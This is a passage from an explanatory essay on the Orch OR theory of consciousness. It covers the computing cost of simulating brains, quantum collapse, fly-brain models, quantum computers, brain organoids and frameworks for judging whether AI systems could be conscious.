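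The simulation also needs little computing power if coherence exists but is limited to small groups of tubulins. Suppose that tubulins are entangled in groups of ten and that decoherence prevents any entanglement between groups. Each group has 1,024 amplitudes, and the microtubule has 1,600 groups, so the program stores about 1.6 million amplitudes, few enough for a laptop. The radical-pair proposals need even less computing power, because two electron spins have four amplitudes, and each nearby nucleus with two spin states doubles that number. A programmer could calculate how the spins affect a chemical reaction and then use the resulting reaction rate in an ordinary model of the neuron.

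The number 2^16,000 is an argument against simulating a brain only if large groups of tubulins stay coherent and entangled, which is the part of Orch OR most in doubt. If experiments showed that they do, the amount of computation required could become a serious obstacle, even without any new physics.

### A collapse that no program can reproduce

If Penrose is right about collapse, a program could include every atom in the brain and every quantum amplitude and still have no rule for choosing which alternative survives each collapse. Adding detail usually makes a simulation more accurate, as when a weather program divides the air into smaller cells, but it would not supply this rule.

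Sergi and colleagues suggest a partial workaround. Their method treats the microtubule as quantum and its surroundings as classical, and follows many sample histories interrupted by sudden quantum jumps. The program must set the time of each jump. They would like to use Penrose's collapse formula, but they regard the exact timing as non-computable, so they propose a random approximation.

Such a program could help researchers study how the rest of the cell affects superpositions. But it would replace the non-computable part of the theory with random numbers, and Penrose thinks that part is essential to human understanding. If a complete brain simulated this way behaved normally in every respect, that would be strong evidence that behavior does not require non-computable collapse.

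A simulation could substitute random numbers for the choices in the brain if nothing but their probabilities mattered. Penrose's theory makes a difference only if the actual choices help a person understand something in a way that random choices with the same probabilities would not.

### Wrong behavior and missing experience

A simulated brain could fail by behaving incorrectly. Its neurons might fire at the wrong times, or it might be unable to understand things the original person understands. It could also behave correctly but have no experience.

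Penrose's position C implies that a program simulating a brain will eventually behave differently from the brain, and he also thinks the program will have no experience. In Orch OR, the behavior would differ because the program leaves out the quantum collapses, which influence when neurons fire.

Supporters of Orch OR do not always distinguish these predictions. Sergi and colleagues write that an automaton whose thoughts and behavior came only from computation would be equivalent to a zombie. In philosophy, a zombie is usually a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. If collapse is non-computable and affects behavior in the way Penrose thinks, a computer program could not be a zombie in this sense, because its behavior would eventually differ from a conscious person's.

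It is unclear how soon a simulation would go wrong. Hameroff and Penrose accept that people do many complex things on "auto-pilot", without consciousness. A simulation might do all of these correctly and fail only at tasks that need conscious understanding. But Hameroff and Penrose don't list such tasks or estimate how often a program would go wrong. If a simulation succeeded at something difficult, a defender of the theory could say that the task had not required consciousness.

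If microtubules compute classically or follow standard quantum mechanics, a large enough simulation should reproduce the brain's behavior, but that would not settle whether it is conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain would not produce a mind, just as simulating a hurricane does not make anything wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) replies that a simulated calculator really does add. A hurricane's wetness depends on what it is made of, whereas addition depends only on how the calculator processes numbers. Searle's comparison does not show whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition.

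If consciousness is a physical quantum state, simulating that state on an ordinary computer would not produce consciousness, just as simulating a hurricane does not produce wind. An ordinary computer simulates a superposition by storing its amplitudes as numbers in memory cells that are each in a definite state, so the computer is not in that superposition itself. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that if theories like Orch OR are right, AI systems that run on classical bits can't be conscious, though systems using qubits might be. Someone who thinks quantum processes matter only for what they compute could reply that the classical simulation would also be conscious, though it would run very slowly.

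Chalmers argues that a correct simulation would not lack experience. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person's behavior never changes, so they keep saying they feel normal. If their experience were fading, they would be badly mistaken about it while otherwise thinking clearly, which Chalmers finds implausible.

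This is a reasonable challenge to someone who accepts that the chips could copy the neurons' behavior. Penrose can reject that premise, because he thinks no chip that runs a program could always send the same signals as a neuron whose microtubules take part in conscious collapses. Campero and colleagues also mention an objection unrelated to quantum physics, from the philosopher Rosa Cao. She argues that a simple chip could not replace a neuron, because the replacement would have to respond to a great variety of chemicals and keep changing its own connections, as a real neuron does.

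### Do fly-brain simulations test the prediction?

The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which researchers have simulated nearly an entire adult brain from a map of its neurons and synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron builds up charge from incoming signals, gradually loses it, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses from one neuron to another determines how strongly the first affects the second, and the first neuron's predicted signaling chemical determines whether it excites or inhibits the second.

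When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. The researchers tested many of these predictions in living flies, for instance by using light to switch on particular neurons, and most were correct. The model was also accurate for a circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae when something touches them.

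The model contains no microtubules and is small enough to run on a laptop. At Hameroff and Penrose's rate of 10^16 operations per second per neuron, simulating the tubulins in a fly's brain would take more than a thousand exascale computers. Fly neurons are much smaller than human ones, so the true number would be lower, but the comparison shows how much detail the model omits while still making useful predictions.

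Later projects have made such simulations faster or connected them to a body. In 2025, Wang, Theilman and colleagues ran the fly's wiring map on Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed to imitate firing neurons. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a model based on the work of Shiu and colleagues controlling a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. The engineers had to choose which of the model's output neurons controlled which movements, and separate software coordinated the legs, so the fly's lifelike walking is not evidence that the brain model alone can produce it.

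These simulations are some evidence against the idea that a model must include microtubules to predict even simple behavior. They hardly test Penrose's prediction, because his argument is about understanding. Feeding and grooming in response to a taste or touch are close to reflexes, which Hameroff and Penrose could attribute to auto-pilot.

Orch OR might still apply to flies. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a 25-millisecond conscious moment takes about 20,000 neurons, and a fly has around 140,000. However, they assume a billion tubulins per neuron, which is probably far too many for a fly. Even if flies are conscious, the theory doesn't include an account of what their consciousness helps them do.

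The comparison with real flies is also too coarse to show whether something inside the neurons influences individual pulses. Shiu and colleagues mainly checked which neurons become active and what the fly does as a result. Hameroff and Penrose's evidence is that a neuron's firing threshold varies widely from one pulse to the next. A model could identify the right neurons and still mistime their individual pulses.

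If the simulations failed at more complex behavior, the failure would also be hard to interpret. The 2024 model treats all neurons as electrically alike and silent unless stimulated. It leaves out gap junctions, learning, and many of the chemicals that change how a hungry or frightened fly responds. Any of these omissions could cause mistakes, and programmers know how to add what is missing. A failure would begin to support Penrose only if it persisted after those additions, and even then the missing ingredient might be an ordinary but undiscovered biological process.

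## Which physical machines could meet the requirement

Penrose's argument rules out programs, but not machines in general. If gravity-related collapse is real and its outcome is non-computable, an engineer would not have to write a rule for that outcome. A device that collapsed in the right way would supply it physically. Orch OR would ask three things of such a device:

1. It needs a superposition of arrangements that differ in where mass is, by enough for gravity to collapse it in a useful time. In a 1998 paper for the Royal Society, Hameroff estimated that a moment of about 100 milliseconds takes a few nanograms.
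2. It has to stay isolated until the superposition collapses by itself, which Hameroff and Penrose call "self-measurement".
3. The outcome has to matter to the rest of the device. Closer to Truth's *Penrose-Hameroff's Orchestrated Objective Reduction* quotes Penrose's explanation that the system needs a global organization, so that the collapses make a big difference to the network of neurons.

The requirement does not specify tubulin. Hameroff called proteins, and microtubules in particular, the biological materials "best suited" to the job, which leaves room for other materials. The collapse formula covers the first condition, but Hameroff and Penrose give no measure of organization, so the last column of this table relies partly on judgment.

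| Device | Enough mass in superposition? | Isolated until it collapses by itself? | Would the outcome matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional chip | No | No | No, by design |
| Neuromorphic chip (circuits that imitate neurons) | No | No | No, by design |
| Quantum computer | Almost none | No, engineers measure it first | Yes, but the outcome is random |
| Engineered tubulin array | Enough material, but no demonstrated superposition | Unknown | Only with inputs and outputs that nobody has designed |
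| Cultured human neurons or brain organoid | Perhaps enough material, but no demonstrated superposition | As doubtful as in a brain | Possibly, through the firing of neurons |

On Penrose's view, collapses happen in ordinary chips, as they do in rocks. But chip designers make transistors read as 0 or 1 regardless of what individual particles do, so no single collapse affects the result. Neuromorphic chips, such as the Loihi 2 chip that ran the fly's wiring map, resemble a brain in their connections and the timing of their pulses. That might be enough on a neuron-level theory, but it doesn't bring them closer to meeting Orch OR's conditions.

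An engineered array could easily contain enough tubulin. The 2 × 10^10 tubulins that Hameroff and Penrose need for a 25-millisecond moment weigh about 4 nanograms and would form about 12 meters of microtubule, which would fit in a test tube. An engineer could also try surroundings that a cell can't provide, such as ones with fewer stray ions. It would be harder to put the tubulins into one joint superposition, protect it, and connect it to something that uses the outcome.

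### Why a quantum computer may not be enough

Chandaria and colleagues conclude that systems built on qubits might be conscious. This holds for quantum theories in general, but Orch OR seems to rule out consciousness in today's quantum computers.

One problem is that the two states of a qubit don't have to differ in where any mass is. In a trapped-ion computer, they are usually two internal states of an atom whose nucleus stays in place. In a superconducting computer, they differ in the charge or current in a small circuit, so the particles that move are electrons, each about 22,000 times lighter than a carbon atom. Engineers have little reason to move more mass, since this would usually make the qubit harder to isolate.

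Hameroff estimated in 1998 that a single isolated atom in superposition would take a million years to collapse by itself, assuming its nucleus is in two places about one nuclear diameter apart. If 1,000 atoms were all displaced that far in one joint superposition, they would take about 1,000 years. A collapse in 25 milliseconds would require about 10^15 atoms.

The other problem is how a calculation ends. Engineers measure the qubits with outside equipment, usually within a second of starting. On Penrose's view, the equipment then triggers the collapse, and the outcome is random. Hameroff considered this an essential difference between Orch OR and the quantum computers engineers had in mind. In those computers, he wrote, the outside world interrupts the quantum state and adds randomness to a deterministic calculation, whereas in Orch OR the state collapses on its own and the outcome reflects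 a non-computable influence.

Leaving the qubits unmeasured would not solve this, because stray fields and heat end even the longest-lived superpositions within hours, not centuries. An engineer might instead link the qubits to something heavier. The one-nanogram mirror that Penrose and his colleagues proposed to put into superposition would be heavy enough. The mirror alone would meet the first two conditions but not the third, so its collapse would be at most "proto-conscious". If its position depended on the result of a quantum calculation, its collapse would select that result. The device might then meet all three conditions, but no one can yet keep an object that heavy in superposition for long enough.

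Hameroff doesn't seem to object to quantum computers in principle. In the same paper, he wrote that a properly arranged and isolated array of protein qubits could be a quantum computer.

### Coupling a brain to a quantum processor

Hartmut Neven, who works on quantum computers at Google, has a theory with very different implications for existing machines. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms, rather than when one collapses. The coauthors include Christof Koch, who had argued against quantum explanations of consciousness in 2006.

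They leave out gravity because nobody has observed it causing a collapse. Their objection to collapse itself involves three entangled qubits in different places. Suppose someone measures one of them, which collapses the joint state:

- If only the qubit measured first has an experience, relativity causes trouble, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which measurement came first.
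- If all three have an experience at once, someone could use the measurements to send a message faster than light, by a kind of Morse code.

The second point holds only if someone at a distant qubit could tell that the experience had occurred, and in standard quantum mechanics nothing measurable changes there. A defender of collapse could therefore accept that the distant experience has no detectable effect and can't be used to send a message. But this would be awkward for Orch OR, which holds that conscious moments influence behavior.

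If Neven and colleagues' conjecture is right, mass and isolation from measurement no longer matter, and a quantum processor would already have very simple experiences each time it put its qubits into superposition. Under Orch OR, the same processor would have only the random proto-conscious events that also occur in a rock.

Neven and colleagues propose testing the conjecture by linking a person's brain to a quantum processor so that the two become entangled. If the brain's quantum state has N possible arrangements and the processor's has M, the joint state has N × M. They predict that the person would report a richer experience while connected. They hope to learn which physical states go with which feelings by comparing the reports with measurements of the qubits. They think similar experiments could test Penrose's original proposal, under which a collapse into a state that takes more bits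 to describe should feel richer.

No existing brain–computer interface can carry entanglement, and Neven and colleagues don't commit to which part of a neuron the processor should connect to. The experiment would also need a control, because ordinary signals from the processor could change what a person feels, as electrical stimulation does. Researchers would have to compare the entangled link with one that sent the same ordinary signals without entanglement, and keep the person from knowing which was on.

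Neven and colleagues suggest a simpler first test, in which experimenters connect two room-temperature qubits only through a biological sample, such as a microtubule, a nerve cell or a brain organoid. This test relies on the same reasoning as the heartbeat signal in brain scans, but it would be much cleaner because the experimenters would prepare and measure both qubits themselves. A positive result would not show that the sample has anything to do with consciousness, because an ordinary optical fiber can also carry entanglement.

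They conclude that ordinary computers may never be conscious and that consciousness needs a "quantum Turing machine". This claim has to be about what the machine physically does, not which results it can calculate. Neven and colleagues also suggest that forming a superposition lets an organism choose which alternative it will experience. This would make quantum states a source of agency, the ability to decide and act.

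### Why an agent cannot be purely quantum

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue that quantum states alone cannot make decisions. McQueen is the philosopher who defended Orch OR after the Gran Sasso experiment. The three authors call a system "purely quantum" if it has no decoherence and no collapse. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They accept that people also call simpler things agents, such as thermostats, but their argument is about deliberation.

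Someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus has to imagine both, starting from the same facts about the weather and the bus schedule. In effect, this takes one copy of the model for each option. A classical computer can copy data as often as it likes, but a quantum system can't copy an unknown quantum state. The proof of this result, the no-cloning theorem, is short. Suppose a machine copies electron spins correctly when they are up or down:

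up → up up

down → down down

Quantum states evolve linearly, which means that a superposition of inputs leads to the same superposition of outputs. A sideways electron, (up + down)/√2, therefore becomes

(up up + down down)/√2

This is one entangled pair. Two separate sideways electrons would be

(up up + up down + down up + down down)/2

So a machine that copies up and down correctly fails on the sideways electron. Imperfect copying is possible. The best general method makes two copies, each with a fidelity (a score for how closely it matches the original) of 5/6. As the number of copies increases, the fidelity drops toward 2/3. A random guess would average 1/2.

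Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the environment supplies as many identical copies as the agent wants. The agent can now try each action on a separate copy, but it still can't reliably choose the better one. In one of their examples, the agent wants an electron to be up, and it can either leave the electron alone or flip it. If the electron is down, the agent tries both actions, finds that flipping works, and succeeds every time. If the electron is in a superposition that is three-quarters up, leaving it alone would score 0.75. But both trials now end in superpositions, so the agent gets no definite result. It performs a mixture of the two actions and scores 0.625, which is worse than if it had not deliberated.

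The difficulty disappears if the agent knows in advance that every electron is either up or down. It can then copy their states perfectly and always pick the right action. Decoherence similarly leaves everyday objects in definite positions, which is why people can make decisions in a quantum world. The argument therefore shows that an agent needs classical information it can copy, but doesn't rule out that quantum processes could help.

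### What this means for Orch OR and for a machine

Adlam and colleagues note that Orch OR has no explicit account of deliberation, so they consider how it might work. One possibility is that deliberation happens entirely in a quantum state in the microtubules. In that case, if the microtubules have no record of what kind of classical information they are receiving, they can't copy it. If they do have one, the quantum calculation might only take definite states to other definite states, which a classical system could do just as well. If the calculation creates real superpositions instead, supporters have to explain how an isolated quantum system stores information about which states count as definite.

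Quantum computation can be useful even when the input is classical. A quantum computer starts with classical data, processes it using superpositions and ends with a classical answer. To find the best of a million actions, a quantum search needs on the order of a thousand evaluations, while a classical search without further clues may need a million. But the quantum search still has to end in a measurement or collapse, so the complete agent is not purely quantum.

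Orch OR as Hameroff and Penrose describe it isn't purely quantum either, since it gets its input from synapses and each collapse leaves the tubulins in definite states. The argument therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it favors a version in which classical activity in neurons handles memory and decisions, while collapses in microtubules provide the experience.

This leaves the problem of how the two parts communicate. A person who has seen something red can remember it and talk about it, so information about the experience has to reach the classical part. Adlam and colleagues argue that the final states of the tubulins are not enough, because in Orch OR the experience is the collapse itself, and different experiences could leave the same final state. The brain could report what it experienced if supporters added a rule that each final state goes with only one experience, but nobody has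 worked out such a rule.

A machine of this kind would need a classical computer to hold its world model, compare actions and control its movements. It would also need a quantum part with enough displaced mass to collapse by itself. The computer would set the starting state of the quantum part, leave it alone, and read the result after the collapse.

Timing would be difficult because the moment of collapse is random and the computer can't check whether it has happened. Checking too early would be an outside measurement. If the average time is 25 milliseconds, waiting 75 milliseconds leaves a 5 percent chance that the superposition has not collapsed. Waiting longer reduces this risk but requires longer isolation.

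It would also be hard to find out whether such a machine was conscious. The classical computer would produce everything the machine said, and an engineer could secretly replace the quantum part with a source of random numbers. If the machine behaved just as well afterward, its behavior would not be evidence that the quantum part had mattered. Penrose would expect the machine to lose some of its understanding, so the swap would be a fairly direct test of his claim.

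### Organoids and cultured neurons

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells. Neven and colleagues describe organoids that are 2 to 3 millimeters wide, with about 100,000 neurons and fast, structured electrical activity. Their living neurons already contain microtubules, so a builder would not have to engineer the quantum part. If Orch OR is right about brains, organoids are the most obvious artificial candidates for consciousness.

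Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a conscious moment involves 1,000 to 20,000 neurons. An organoid would have enough neurons by that estimate, and even a small dish of cultured neurons might. If all 100,000 neurons in an organoid took part, the collapse would come after about 5 milliseconds.

But these estimates assume sharply located nuclei. If the nuclei were as blurred as those in the Gran Sasso crystal, a 25-millisecond moment would require more than 10^20 tubulins, and an organoid has only about 10^14.

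It is less clear whether the collapses in an organoid would count as orchestrated. Its neurons fire and exchange signals, which might be enough to set tubulin states and respond to the outcome. But it usually has no senses or body, so its activity isn't about anything in the outside world. Hameroff and Penrose write that biology made these events meaningful by coupling them to neuronal activity. They don't say how much coupling is needed, so under the theory an organoid could fall anywhere between a rock and a simple animal.

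Neuron-level theories give different reasons for doubt, such as the lack of long-distance feedback between specialized regions. Many versions of these theories also allow that a large enough computer could be conscious. Under Orch OR, a few millimeters of living tissue would be a better candidate than any data center, however intelligent its programs.

Neven and colleagues plan to expose organoids to different xenon isotopes to see whether those with nuclear spin are weaker anesthetics, as they were in mice. They also plan to measure the pressure at which each isotope immobilizes fruit flies. Since an organoid has no righting reflex, the researchers would have to look for changes in its electrical activity. A difference between isotopes would be a valuable replication and would make the process responsible easier to find. It would not show that the organoid had been conscious before the xenon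 exposure, because an anesthetic can quiet neurons whether or not they support any experience.

### How two assessment frameworks classify the quantum requirement

Researchers who assess AI systems for consciousness have to decide how to treat theories like Orch OR. In November 2025, Campero and colleagues sorted 14 objections to digital consciousness by subject and strength. The subject can be what a system computes, the algorithm it uses or its physical makeup. The strength depends on whether the objection's conclusion is that computation alone does not determine consciousness, that there are serious practical obstacles to digital consciousness, or that a digital system can never be conscious.

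Orch OR appears in two places in this scheme. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem concerns what a system can compute, and if correct it makes digital consciousness impossible. The claim that consciousness needs quantum properties concerns physical makeup. Campero and colleagues put this claim in the weakest category, though they say this depends on the details. It probably belongs in the strongest category if consciousness needs quantum computation and quantum computation doesn't count as digital. But a standard quantum computer wouldn't satisfy Orch OR under either definition of "digital", because it also lacks the required collapse.

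Chandaria and colleagues (September 2026) describe systems at five levels of detail: behavior, computation, the causal structure of the physical parts, the self-maintenance of an organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. They treat quantum theories as a restriction on the third level, not as a separate level. The parts must influence one another in the right pattern and do so through quantum processes. Under these theories, a feature at that level counts as a sign of consciousness only if the required physics produces it, so a classical chip could have the right pattern and still not meet the requirement.

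A mechanism might itself be part of what makes a system conscious, or it might only be the one practical way to achieve the right organization. Orch OR makes the first, stronger claim. It holds that each collapse is a conscious moment, so no other mechanism could replace it.

This treatment fits the physical side of Orch OR better than it fits Penrose's claim about computation. Chandaria and colleagues write that a classical simulation of the quantum processes would have the right computational organization and lack only the physics. Penrose denies that it would have even the right computational organization, because he thinks no program can reproduce the outcome of the collapse. Chandaria and colleagues also place Orch OR and Neven's conjecture in the same category, although the two disagree about whether today's quantum processors have experiences. To apply the framework to a quantum computer,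 an assessor would have to replace the single quantum restriction with at least two, one requiring that superpositions form and one requiring that they collapse under their own gravity.
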